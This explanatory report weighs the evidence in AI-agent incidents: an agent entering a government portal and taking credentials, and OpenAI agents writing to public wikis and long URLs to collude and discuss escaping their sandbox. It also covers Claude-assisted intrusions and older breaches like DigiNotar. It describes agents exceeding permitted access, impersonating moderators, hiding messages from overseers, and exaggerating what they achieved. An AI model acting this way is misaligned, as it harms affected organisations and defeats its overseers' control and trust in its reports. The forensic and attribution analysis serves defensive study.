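Most of the remaining disagreements are about specific facts, and somebody probably holds, or once held, a record of each.

| Dispute | Records that would settle it | Holder |
|---|---|---|
| Did the portal refuse the agent? | Status codes for its requests on 18 June from 18:00 to 19:00 UTC; the matching tool results; the health institute's log for the preceding hours | Services Australia, OpenAI, the institute |
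| Which commands ran? | The text of each tool call; the reporting software's own log; the server's record of programs started | OpenAI, Services Australia |
| Was it a test file, a chart image or a database change? | The file's name, hash and creation time; a backup from after 19 June; the database's log of changes | Services Australia, OpenAI |
| Which credentials did the agent retrieve, and did anyone use them? | The tool results containing them; logins to those accounts since 19 June; the date of replacement | OpenAI, Services Australia |
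| Why did OpenAI's statement about credentials change? | Its internal findings as of 12 August, 10 September and 28 September | OpenAI |
| What was open to guests in June? | The portal's settings and change history; any archived copy closer to the date | Services Australia, Internet Archive |
| Could the agent have reached personal records? | A list of what the guest account and the stolen credentials could open, plus access logs for those systems | Services Australia |
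| Did the agency miss an alert? | Its alert queue for 19 June and its log retention settings | Services Australia |

The test file may be the easiest evidence to check first. OpenAI found no sign that the model had deleted anything, so the file could still have been on the server in September unless a routine clean-up had removed it. If the agency found the file, it could compare the name, contents and creation time with the transcript in minutes, and a match would confirm that OpenAI's agent could write to the server.

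The creation time would be essential because the file's name and contents, both "test", are too generic to identify it reliably. The agency's penetration testers may well have left a file just like it when they checked the vulnerability. A file dated between 4 and 5 am on 19 June would be much harder to confuse with theirs.

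## Agents on public wikis: attribution by outsiders

Services Australia learned whose agent had entered its portal because OpenAI wrote to it. For a few little-used wikis, outside researchers first identified OpenAI from public records, and the company confirmed it afterwards. Sydney Von Arx and three other researchers announced this on 4 September 2026 in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. They had found about 18,000 posts by AI agents working on timed questions about public statistics. The agents could read the internet but were not supposed to write to it. They discovered that some old wikis accepted their edits, and used those wikis to swap answers.

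Most of the posts were on DSEwiki, a 25-year-old German-language site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers had gone looking for stray agents after the attack on Hugging Face. They asked the AI model Kimi K3 what kinds of website such agents might be able to write to, and its suggestions included early wikis (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*).

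### What the public records contained

The wiki kept old versions of its pages, so the researchers could rebuild text that a volunteer moderator had deleted. Murtuza (2026) counts 14,591 page revisions and 5,217 deletions in the released data in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*. The record is not quite complete, because DSEwiki saves only edits of more than 64 characters and, according to collusion.wiki, a few deleted pages are unrecoverable. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) therefore slightly overstate its coverage when they call it complete in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*.

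The researchers also had partly redacted network addresses and the names that agents chose for themselves. The visible part of an address often shows which cloud company owns it, but not which customer was renting the machine. To protect privacy, the released data leave out ordinary visitors and contain only the moderators' deletions and the edits that the researchers believed came from agents. Readers therefore can't check how the researchers told agents from ordinary visitors. Nobody outside OpenAI had the agents' instructions or chains of thought.

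### How well each item fits the alternatives

OpenAI might have been running the agents, or a customer might have been running them on OpenAI's models. Or a person or another company's model might have been falsely using OpenAI's name.

| Evidence | OpenAI ran the agents | A customer ran OpenAI's models | An impostor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic from Microsoft's Azure cloud | Likely | Plausible | Plausible |
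| Names that mention OpenAI | Likely | About as likely | Very likely |
| Thousands of runs of timed lookup tasks | Likely | Unlikely, unless the customer tests or trains models | Unlikely for a person, likely for another developer |
| Visits from OpenAI addresses | Likely | Likely, if OpenAI noticed the misuse | Possible, if someone complained |
| Activity stopping a day later | Likely | Likely, if OpenAI suspended the account | Unlikely |

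According to ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*, 98.5% of the nearly 17,000 agent edits on DSEwiki came from Azure, which OpenAI often uses. But anyone can rent Azure machines. Suppose 90% of agent groups run by OpenAI connect from Azure, compared with 20% of those run by anyone else. Azure traffic would then be 4.5 times as likely if OpenAI ran the agents as if someone else did. The number of edits adds very little evidence, because an operator that rents from Azure can send thousands of edits from there as easily as one.

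The agents' names are weaker evidence that they came from OpenAI than they appear to be. De Marzo and colleagues studied 1,201 names used by agents that wrote on the task pages. Of these, 432 contained "Open" and 121 contained "OAI", which is consistent with the reported figure of roughly half. But the agents copied each other's names. When two in ten of the last 30 names contained "Scout", for example, about two in ten newcomers used it in their own. Only 6% of name parts had not appeared in an earlier name. A few early visitors, from OpenAI or elsewhere, could therefore have set the pattern for the rest. Counting the 553 names as independent evidence would greatly overstate the case for OpenAI. Even if each name were only 10% more likely to come from OpenAI's agents than from anyone else's, the combined odds would be 1.1⁵⁵³, or nearly 10²³ to 1.

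The agents also impersonated the wiki's moderators, so they were evidently willing to use false names. People can also pose as agents. 404 Media found that an exposed system on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, let humans post as any agent.

The tasks are better evidence of who ran the agents. Each task had about five rounds with waiting periods between them, and agents in later rounds left answers for those still in earlier ones. Running the same questions thousands of times in sandboxes is normal for a company that trains or tests models but unusual for an ordinary customer. This doesn't distinguish OpenAI from other such companies, though. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists a case in which models from MiniMax, Zhipu and xAI tried to get around website restrictions during public benchmark runs.

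TechSpot lists fetches by ChatGPT separately from visits from addresses owned by OpenAI. OpenAI says ChatGPT makes such fetches when a user asks it something, so a curious stranger or the wiki's own moderator could have caused them. Visits by OpenAI's staff are more informative than these fetches. The first visits from OpenAI-related addresses were on 21 June, and 33 such addresses appeared on 26 June.

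The agents stopped editing on 22 June, after making edits on 26 of the previous 30 days, and did not return except for a few edits on 1 and 2 July. The moderator had not driven them away, since De Marzo and colleagues found that only 292 of 4,024 pages were deleted and not recreated at that point. If the surge that began on 16 June was equally likely to end on any of the next 30 days, it had about a 7% chance of ending on the day of the first visit or the day after. Coincidence is therefore a weak explanation, but it can't be ruled out. The surge might have attracted the visitors, and a batch of tests might have finished after a week.

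### Evidence that cannot be counted twice

The stop points to OpenAI mainly because it came so soon after the visits, so the two count as one piece of evidence. They are fairly good evidence that OpenAI had some control over the agents. They are much weaker evidence that the agents were OpenAI's own, because a company that caught a customer misusing its models would also look at the wiki and then cut the customer off.

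The names and task descriptions come from the posts, so one determined author could have invented both. The server recorded the IP addresses, which are harder to fake, although collusion.wiki also found agents connecting through Tor, Amazon and DigitalOcean.

The best argument against a hoax is the timing. Nearly all the posts predate the Hugging Face attack, so a hoaxer would have had no famous incident to imitate. The hoaxer would also have had to write thousands of dull, consistent notes about wages and disease rates on a site that almost nobody read, then wait months without drawing attention to them.

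### OpenAI's models or OpenAI's runs

An OpenAI model can misbehave while someone else is running it, as GPT-5.6 Sol did at the UK AI Security Institute. The names, writing style and choice of meeting place of the agents on the wikis are mostly evidence of which model they used. *More than Independent* (2026) simulated a small version of the incident with a quiz game on a stripped-down copy of DSEwiki. The tendency of two copies of a model to settle on the same page helped predict how often groups of up to 16 colluded. That tendency would be the same whether OpenAI or a customer had started the copies.

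Outsiders could infer more about the operator from signs that the agents learned from one run to the next. Willison wondered whether training had built knowledge of the wiki into the model, so that new agents could go straight to it. That would suggest the operator was a developer training the model, since a customer renting a finished model would not normally change it in this way. But new agents could also have learned by reading what earlier ones had left on the wiki, so improvement over time doesn't prove that the model was being trained. The instructions given to the first agents that reached the wiki would help a great deal, but only the operator has them.

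The researchers called OpenAI's role their best guess, which was reasonable given the tasks, the Azure traffic and the visits together. This evidence strongly supported some form of involvement by OpenAI. The case that OpenAI was running the agents itself was decent, but it still depended on ruling out the possibility that a large customer was running them.

### What OpenAI confirmed

Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the agents were its own. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, adds that OpenAI confirmed this only after the story was in the news. OpenAI called the incident an instance of misalignment, similar to others it had disclosed. It argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such incidents and promised a framework of its own.

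OpenAI did not say when it had found out. People familiar with the matter had told reporters that officials knew weeks before publication, and that some staff who wanted a wider investigation met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. Willison points out that this denial is narrow. It doesn't cover resistance from anyone else or the decision to keep quiet.

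The European Commission told reporters that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when. As Nolan explains, the EU's AI Act gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a serious incident, and two days for the worst ones. A report dated early July would show that OpenAI understood the problem long before September. If the report was dated September, OpenAI may have reported late or may have only just worked out what had happened.

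METR and Redwood Research could not have filled this gap from the transcripts they read at OpenAI, because those transcripts began on 26 June, four days after the main activity ended. OpenAI's confirmation also doesn't cover every post or make clear whether the agents were being trained or tested.

### Zenity and Transluce look elsewhere

Zenity Labs' *URL Laundering by Rogue Agents* describes about 1,000 more messages, which agents had packed into long web addresses on four other services. Zenity, a security company, found the addresses in the records of search tools that index links between websites. It searched for links to sites it knew or suspected the agents had used.

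The paper's summary attributes the messages to the same agents, but the detailed section is more tentative. Most of the messages share destinations and identifiers with the wiki posts, and some of the same outside services appear in both, but no names match. About a third of the messages concern new subjects, including a school in Srinagar and a South African cycle race, and a few dozen are only tests, with nothing to attribute.

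The shared destinations deserve less weight than Zenity gives them, because Zenity used known destinations to find the messages. Features the search did not select for, such as the format of the labels, are better evidence. Murtuza made a similar mistake with the wiki data. A first test for coordination between agents found that all 2,286,667 pairs of edits it examined had two different authors, but the program had already discarded every pair with the same author. Zenity's dates come from an index that recorded the addresses between 10 May and 20 July. A link can be on a page for weeks before an index records it, so a July date doesn't show that an agent was active in July.

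Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI behaviour, used records from urlquery.net, a security service that opens web pages for users and publishes many of the results. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) released tens of thousands of scans that seemed to come from agents, and linked many of them to the wiki agents through shared targets, tactics and timing. The scans and the wiki edits both fell sharply on the same day, so a cause on the wiki itself, such as a block on new edits, is an unlikely explanation for why the edits stopped.

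The scans extend the timeline back to 6 March, when an agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics tried one route after another. Cable and colleagues have less confidence in traces from November 2025, which are simpler. They also found three attempted hacks of public data providers, and tied two of them to the wiki agents, but not the third, at the University of New Mexico. One of the two targeted the Australian health institute from the Medicare portal case. None of the attempts seems to have worked, but urlquery.net also allows private scans, which Transluce could not see. A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) added traces from the Portuguese web archive Arquivo.pt.

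All of these attributions depend on the wiki attribution. The evidence linking a scan to OpenAI is only as strong as the scan's resemblance to the wiki activity, and OpenAI's confirmation of the wiki agents doesn't strengthen that resemblance. Transluce observes this limit in its later work, listing the model and operator as unknown for one set of newspaper searches through urlquery.net.

### Searching for phrases

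Volunteers joined the search within hours of the September report. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* describes how the researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller gave the wiki data to an AI agent and told it to look for the same odd names and phrases elsewhere. His group soon found at least 14 sites. Most had only a handful of posts, and most had not been traced to any company. Investigators gave Reuters different counts, and Reuters could not verify each claim, but everyone it spoke to put the number of sites above ten.

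Imitation became a much greater risk after 4 September, because anyone can now copy the names and phrases, and an AI model that reads about the incident may reproduce them even if nobody intends to deceive. A match is therefore stronger evidence if an archive or server date places it before publication. Such a date doesn't rule out copying, because the wiki was already public and any other agent that found it could have adopted the same habits. Some of the vocabulary is also ordinary and could match by chance. Investigators could estimate how often this happens by searching similar sites for the same phrases in text from the years before the agents appeared.

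Missed activity is probably the larger problem. Murtuza first searched the wiki data with words like "send", "reply" and "contact" to find messages between agents, and found 33. The agents had written about relays, cohorts and timers. Adding those words raised the count to 4,320, so the first search had caught less than 1% of that total. Murtuza then read 132 of the matches, and all of them contained at least one of the stronger terms. This check gives some protection against false matches, but it can't reveal messages that use none of the words on the new list.

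A list based on one site may also fail on another. De Marzo and colleagues found that each wiki page had its own conventions, and that about two of the five most common name pieces changed from one day to the next. Searching by name would have found none of Zenity's 1,000 messages. Investigators could test how well a search works on new pages by building it from half of the wiki's pages and counting how many agent posts it finds on the other half, although other sites may differ from the wiki more than its two halves differ from each other.

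Some traces don't depend on wording. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Kenneth DeGraff found agents' queries for FBI crime data in a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University. The agents had requested one campus news address tens of thousands of times, and the page had logged the queries attached to that address.

### What a developer could release

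A developer could confirm that agents were its own without publishing their transcripts, as long as it supplied information that was not already public. Quoting the wiki posts would prove nothing, since anyone can read them. The developer could instead supply the agents' full network addresses, which its gateway should have logged and which also appear in the wiki's server logs. The wiki's operator could pick 100 edits at random and ask for the address behind each. A company guessing among 50 possible addresses would get about two right, whereas one with the real logs should get nearly all of them.

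The developer could then publish the model's name, whether the runs were its own or a customer's, whether they were for training or testing, and how many runs wrote to the site each day. Outsiders could compare those totals with the public record, which shows 505 new names on 16 June alone. One agent might use several names, so the numbers need not be equal, but a large gap would suggest missing runs or a second operator. The developer could also give the date and reason for the shutdown, which would answer much of what OpenAI left open in September.

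To refute a claim, a developer would need to say which runs it searched and how many known examples the search caught. If a customer was responsible, neither the developer nor Microsoft would have to name the customer. The developer could state that it had suspended an account on a given date, and Microsoft could confirm that the addresses belonged to somebody else. If the developer had made cryptographic commitments to its logs at the time, it would be harder to put together a convenient answer later.

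Developers could also make their agents easier to recognise by having them sign their requests. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* points to published keys that websites can use to check whether a request came from that product, and Willison found the signature in the requests it sent. An impostor who copies a username still can't sign a new request without the private key. A missing signature proves little, because requests that an agent sends through another service usually lack one. Even a valid signature wouldn't show who gave the agent its instructions, since Cloudflare classes ChatGPT agent as a bot that end users can control.

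## Attacks directed by customers: how much did the AI do?

In nearly all the incidents so far, the organisation that gave the agents their task was training or testing them. When a paying customer, or someone using a customer's account, directs the agent in an attack, the developer sees the account's activity and the affected party sees an intrusion. The human may make many of their decisions where neither can see them.

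Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes such a case. A group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, and believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state, used the coding agent Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days banning accounts and notifying organisations.

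Anthropic validated only "a handful" of successful intrusions. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reported at least 30 breaches, mistakenly counting targets as victims. Anthropic hasn't explained how it validated the handful, and Claude's own reports would not be enough. Tangermann's *Hackers Told Claude They Were Just Conducting a Test* quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, as saying that Claude "would exaggerate its access and capabilities". Data that came back from the target would be better evidence, and confirmation from the target would be better still.

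Anthropic first wrote in a shorter post that the AI made thousands of requests per second. A day after publication, it corrected this to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". That is still too fast for a person typing, but an ordinary vulnerability scanner without AI can easily match it.

### What 80 to 90% is a share of

Anthropic's most quoted figure is that AI did 80–90% of the work, but Anthropic has described that work in several ways. The full report refers to "all tactical work", and estimates the human contribution as 10–20% of "total effort". The shorter post refers to the campaign as a whole. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, gave Congress two more descriptions in December 2025, both in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). He applied the figure to campaign tasks in his written statement, and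 to work "that previously required humans to do" in his spoken one. Anthropic says it based the figure on the operation's tempo, request volumes and activity patterns, but it has not published a calculation.

Two examples in the full report allow a rough check of the 80–90% figure. In one, Claude spends one to four hours finding and exploiting a vulnerability, and the human operator spends two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude spends two to six hours extracting a database, and the operator spends five to 20 minutes. In both, Claude's share of the time is between 86% and 99%. Claude also takes 14 of the 16 listed steps in the first example (88%) and nine of 11 in the second (82%). Both step shares fall within 80–90%, so Anthropic may have counted something like steps. But the steps involve very different amounts of work. Scanning a target's infrastructure counts as one step, and so does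 approving the attack.

Suppose an agent works for three hours on a single intrusion and sends 2,000 requests. The operator spends nine minutes on it and makes five decisions, such as choosing the target and approving the use of stolen passwords. The agent makes 15 choices of its own that affect the outcome, such as which flaw to try first. One person had earlier spent 160 hours building the software that runs the agents. Divided across 30 targets, that is 320 minutes per target.

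| What is counted | AI | Human | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 2,000 requests | 5 decisions | 99.8% |
| Time during the intrusion | 180 minutes | 9 minutes | 95% |
| Choices that affect the outcome | 15 | 5 | 75% |
| Time, including building the software | 180 minutes | 329 minutes | 35% |
| Permission to start the next stage | 0 | 5 | 0% |

Time is a sensible measure for estimating how many more attacks a group could run with the same staff. Graham's estimate that Claude did the work of a ten-person team under one operator is useful for the same purpose. The last row matters more for deciding who was responsible for an intrusion. Counting actions is probably the worst choice, because an agent that sent another 1,000 useless requests would have a higher share without having achieved anything more.

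Klein told CyberScoop that humans built the software, and that building it was the hardest part of the whole system. Claude also used ordinary scanners and password crackers, so anyone measuring the AI's share has to decide whether to count their work as the AI's. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, complained that outsiders still could not tell which tasks AI had sped up and which "could have been done with standard tooling".

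Anthropic also acknowledges that it could see only the use of Claude. It could not directly see operators plan the campaign, use other tools or test passwords by hand. It believes the group later passed its access to other teams, whose work it would not have seen either. Humans could therefore have done well over 10–20% of the whole operation.

The evidence for heavy automation is still good, but the number of approvals is more informative than the percentage. Anthropic puts that number at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. Klein himself described the operation as "not fully automatic or fully agentic".

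### Approvals that never reach the target

The targets' logs could not show how much the AI did. Suppose Claude finishes scanning a company at 10:00, the operator reads its findings and approves an attack at 10:40, and the attack starts a minute later. The company's log has a 41-minute gap, but it would have the same gap if the agent had been busy with another target, reached a usage limit or been waiting for a timer. An operator who approved within seconds would leave no noticeable gap. The approval travels between the operator, the operator's software and Anthropic, and does not pass through the company's network. Even Anthropic may not be able to tell whether a person typed it or the software sent it automatically.

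Some operators leave no approvals to count. CloudSEK's *AI agent driven offensive operation* describes files recovered from an attacker who had switched off every approval request in several coding agents and used Telegram to assign and monitor their work. Such an operator can read a progress report and decide to let the agent continue without sending a message.

Telemetry can suggest that an intruder was using AI. In October 2025, the security firm Volexity concluded that a different group was using it, based on the group's nonsensical decisions, its pace and the variety of its campaigns. But Volexity cautioned that no single data point could be conclusive, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. In Huntress' *Codex Red*, security alerts on one machine mixed commands from several intruders with commands from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which the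 legitimate user was running to investigate the problem. An analyst who treated AI use as a sign of the intruder would have mistaken the user's commands for an intruder's.

### Indicators that Anthropic kept private

The full report on GTG-1002 contains no indicators of compromise. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote that it had nothing defenders could act on. Another specialist, who uses the name djnn, wrote that such a report would normally include domain names, file hashes, network addresses and the tools the attackers used. Without these, a company could not check whether it had been a target.

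Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but did not want to make them public. Graham added that the recipients included other AI developers. Neither explained why Anthropic withheld the indicators from the public. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) quotes Beaumont as suspecting that Anthropic did not want anyone to challenge its account, but he offered no evidence for this.

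There are good reasons to withhold some of this information. The group routed its traffic through a network built to disguise its origin, so some of the addresses may have belonged to bystanders or quickly gone out of use. It relied mostly on open-source tools, whose hashes would also appear at companies that had hired legitimate security testers. Keeping the information from the group itself is a weaker reason, since Anthropic had already banned its accounts.

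Private sharing works for organisations that Anthropic recognised in its transcripts, but it is much less useful to one that Anthropic missed and that has no sharing agreement. Publishing even a short list of addresses and the dates they were used would have let such an organisation check its own records and let outsiders test part of Anthropic's account.

Anthropic does not appear to have released the indicators since. A public catalogue of threat research tags Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report with dozens of numbered groups, but not GTG-1002. The *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used database of attack techniques, contains no addresses or hashes.

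### Has anyone else confirmed it?

No target appears to have identified itself, and no government appears to have published its own evidence. Fox Business reported in November 2025 that independent agencies had not confirmed the attribution to China, which the Chinese embassy called "unfounded speculation" (*Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*). Anthropic told the Wall Street Journal that the attackers had not breached the US government, according to an article in the AI Incident Database.

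The congressional and MITRE accounts of the attack trace back to Anthropic's report, so they don't independently confirm it. When the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) asked Anthropic to testify, the committee based its letter's description of the attack on Anthropic's report and the press coverage. Members then treated the attack as established fact at the hearing. Asked what the Department of Homeland Security and CISA could see of such incidents, Graham said he didn't know. MITRE's entry maps more than 20 techniques, nearly all of them from the same Anthropic report.

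The US Director of National Intelligence could have endorsed the GTG-1002 account in her March 2026 annual threat statement, but her one example of hackers using AI was a data-extortion operation from August 2025 (Gabbard, 2026). That operation closely resembles an earlier case that Anthropic described that month. The omission of GTG-1002 is weak evidence against the account, because she needed only one example and agencies often keep espionage cases secret.

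The attribution to China is also hard to check. Anthropic cites the choice of targets, overlaps with the infrastructure of known Chinese groups, and working hours. The operators worked from roughly nine to six, took lunch breaks, and stopped for a Chinese holiday. Neither Klein nor Graham named the holiday. China had no public holiday between early June and 1 October 2025, and Anthropic dates the first confirmed attacks to within two weeks of its mid-September discovery. Knowing which day the operators stopped would therefore help outsiders judge the evidence.

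### The agent's files on somebody else's server

Records from a 2026 case show much more of what the human did. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes how a friend of the research group discovered that an intruder was using the friend's server to attack others. The friend copied the intruder's working folder before cleaning the machine. The folder contained full installations of Claude Code and Codex, with more than 1,000 sessions, including the attacker's prompts, the tool calls and the chain of thought. Other files documented breaches of at least 14 companies. Hugging Face also recovered agent logs from a hijacked machine, but the OALABS files include what the human typed.

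Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that the attacker's prompts were often as vague as "recon this" and that Claude worked out the details. Claude researched exposed services, wrote the code to attack them and collected the data. It also wrote a report on each successful break-in and estimated what the stolen data was worth. An investigator could use files like these to fill in most rows of the table above, because they show each instruction beside the actions that followed it. They would not include work the attacker did without the agents.

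Anyone relying only on Anthropic's account records could have identified the wrong person. The Claude installation had belonged to a software developer who used it to design websites. Somebody broke into the software developer's rented machine on 2 February 2026 and copied everything to another server two weeks later. According to OALABS, the software developer and the attacker used the same Claude instance. SpecterOps' *Blacklight* (2026) explains that the login files Claude Code and Codex save can let a thief impersonate the user. If that happened here, Anthropic would have seen a single account being used both to build websites and to break into companies.

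The attacker had also asked Claude to improve a résumé containing his full name and location, and he later confirmed his home network address to Claude. OALABS believes he is a young man in Addis Ababa. The résumé alone would be poor proof, since anyone can paste in somebody else's, but investigators can check the address with an internet provider. The logs don't show whether he made any money. Establishing that would take payment records or the victims' own accounts.

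More recovered files are becoming available. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes an exposed server with logs of more than 900 confirmed compromises, and Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* draws on a large collection of prompt logs that attackers left behind. These files are a biased sample because they come from people who made mistakes. A group as careful as GTG-1002 might direct its agents quite differently.

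### Checking recovered sessions

*Lab Notes* (2026) points out that the attacker could have changed or deleted session logs before they were copied. Anyone else with access to the server could have done the same. A forger could change a prompt or a date, or plant a résumé to frame somebody. Inventing 1,000 consistent sessions would be much harder than altering one, although a forger could use AI for that too.

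Missing files are probably a bigger problem than forged ones. Apache SkyWalking's *Replay Claude Code Sessions Without Plugins or Configuration Changes* (2026) notes that a single long task can spread across many files, including those of subordinate agents. The attacker's folder held other stolen Claude installations in compressed archives. If he used any of them on other machines, those sessions would not be in the folder.

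Anthropic and OpenAI could check for both problems using their own records of each model call, which include the number of tokens. *Codex CLI Session Forensics* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that Codex's session files also contain times and token counts. Token counts are useful for matching the two sets of records because the model normally rereads the conversation at every turn. Lengthening an early prompt by ten tokens should therefore raise the input count of each later call by ten, until the agent shortens its history. A careful forger could adjust every count in the file, but not in the developer's records. To detect a word swapped for another with the same number of tokens, the developer would need the text itself or a hash of it.

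Anthropic can also verify the signatures that its API attaches to Claude's reasoning. If the recovered files still contain those signatures, they could show that the reasoning came from Claude, but they would not authenticate the attacker's prompts or the tool results.

The developer could look for missing sessions by comparing the folder with a list of every session on the account during the period. It would have to exclude the website designer's sessions, perhaps by network address. The researchers could send only session identifiers and hashes, so nobody would need to publish the designer's work or the victims' data. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have publicly confirmed the OALABS sessions.

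The developer's records would show that the model issued a command, but not whether the command worked. *agentdfir*, an open-source forensic tool, compares an agent's transcript with the operating system's log of what ran. This comparison is less useful on a server where the intruder could have edited both. The best test of whether Claude's reports of successful break-ins were true is the 14 companies' logs, which the intruder could not have edited unless he had also taken over their logging systems.

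## DigiNotar and Storm-0558: earlier investigations with divided evidence

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority, a company that issues the digital certificates browsers use to check that a website is genuine. In July 2011, an intruder used its servers to issue at least 531 forged certificates for names including Google, Skype and the CIA. Somebody then used a forged Google certificate to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) describes how the Dutch security firm Fox-IT investigated with logs it could not trust, because the intruder had taken over the logging systems.

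In 2023, a group known as Storm-0558 stole US government email from Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft and its customers each had part of the evidence, and a US government board interviewed both sides.

### Logs on the intruder's machines

DigiNotar found the first forged certificates on 19 July, when staff repaired a daily test that had stopped working. The test compared the certificates its servers had issued with its back-office records, and the two didn't match. Staff revoked the forgeries they could find, hired a security firm, and believed by the end of the month that they had contained the breach. They had missed the certificate later used in Iran. On 28 August, a Gmail user there posted a browser warning about it, and two days later DigiNotar called in Fox-IT.

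The intruder had controlled all eight servers that managed certificates, which generally stored their own logs. Fox-IT also found that somebody had deleted database records. It therefore treated suspicious log entries as leads, but did not treat their absence as evidence that nothing had happened.

The logs had a built-in integrity check, a signature over each block of entries. When a DigiNotar employee ran the check, two files failed and the others passed. The signatures could show that nobody had changed the existing entries, but they could not reveal activity that was never logged. On 2 July somebody, presumably the intruder, switched off logging for eight hours on the server that issued government certificates, so there were no entries to sign for that period. Fox-IT also left open whether the software could detect the deletion of a whole log file.

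Revoking a certificate requires its serial number, but the logs recorded only the certificate's name and a checksum that Fox-IT could not reproduce. Fox-IT recovered 332 of the 531 forgeries from the databases, and the Gmail user's post supplied one more, leaving 198 log entries without a serial number. Fox-IT also found 236 serial numbers without a certificate, including 203 on the server that had produced all 198 entries. Many of those 203 probably belong to the missing forgeries, but the records don't show which number belongs to which entry, and software errors could explain some of the numbers. DigiNotar gave up trying to list the bad certificates and, from 1 September, treated every serial number missing from its back-office records as revoked.

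Hardware offered a better way to rule out forgery, because the signing keys were in a separate device and a key could sign only after staff had activated it with a smartcard. Nobody could have forged certificates with a key that stayed inactive throughout the intrusion, whatever the logs contained. DigiNotar had no records of when staff used the cards, though one card had reportedly been in a vault the whole time. On six of the eight servers, the logs showed automatic tasks that needed an active key, so the intruder may have had the chance to use those keys.

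### Certificate checks from 298,140 addresses

When a browser receives a certificate, it can check with the issuer whether the certificate is still valid. The request contains the certificate's serial number, which DigiNotar logged with the time and the sender's network address. Between 30 July and 29 August, DigiNotar's server answered "good" to 654,313 requests about the forged Google certificate, from 298,140 addresses. About 95% of the requests came from Iran. Fox-IT sampled the addresses outside Iran and found mainly proxies, private networks and Tor, which people in Iran could have been using. The logs therefore allowed Fox-IT to show where the certificate was in use without records from the attacker or the victims.

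The count of victims is rough because several people can share an IP address, one person can use several, and some old browsers never sent validity checks. The evidence also existed only because the attacker carelessly left those checks unblocked. Anyone who can intercept a connection can usually block them, and browsers of the time generally accepted a certificate if they got no answer. A log with few requests would therefore have been poor evidence that there were few victims. The requests don't show what the attacker read either. Fox-IT suggested that Google's data could help establish whether anyone had used the stolen logins.

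DigiNotar could have noticed the attack in this log when requests surged on 4 August, 25 days before it revoked the certificate. The certificate was missing from the company's records, but DigiNotar's server still answered "good" because the standard prescribed that response for unknown serial numbers. Routinely comparing incoming serial numbers with the back-office list would have exposed the problem.

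The same log helped Fox-IT trace the intruder. One Iranian address had connected to DigiNotar's web server for a few seconds, apparently because the intruder forgot to use a relay. Someone at that address also checked a forged Yahoo certificate less than two hours after it was created, and the address appeared in the logs of an outside server that the intruder had used as a relay. The Yahoo check is the strongest evidence, because hardly anyone but the intruder could have known that the certificate existed. Even so, the address only identifies an internet connection, not the person using it.

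### From DigiNotar to public certificate logs

The forged Google certificate went unnoticed for 49 days. The Gmail user saw a warning only because Chrome ran an extra check on certificates for Google's own sites. Most website owners had no such protection and no way to find out which certificates had been issued in their name. Only the issuer had a list, and an intruder could make it inaccurate.

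DigiNotar's collapse, which followed a similar breach at the certificate company Comodo that March, added to the pressure for a public record of certificates. Google engineers developed Certificate Transparency, in which certificates go into public logs run by several organisations, and published it as an experimental internet standard in 2013. Since 2018, Chrome has required new certificates from public authorities to come with signed promises from log operators to include them. Somebody who forged a Google certificate today would have to submit it to logs that Google can search, or Chrome would reject it. Cryptography makes it hard for an operator to remove an entry later without detection.

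A public log shows that a certificate exists, but not who asked for it or who encountered it. Fox-IT would still have needed the server logs and the browsers' requests to find that out.

### The State Department's alert and Microsoft's key

Storm-0558 is Microsoft's name for a group that investigators link to the Chinese government. In May and June 2023, it got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The main account of the theft is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The group used a 2016 Microsoft signing key to forge login tokens, which prove to a server that a user has signed in. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let the forged tokens open business and government mailboxes too.

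The State Department caught the intrusion because it paid for a premium licence with a more detailed log, which recorded access to individual mail items. Its staff had also written an alert, called "Big Yellow Taxi", to flag unusual access to mailboxes. The alert went off several times on 16 June. It had produced false alarms before, but staff investigated and contacted Microsoft that day.

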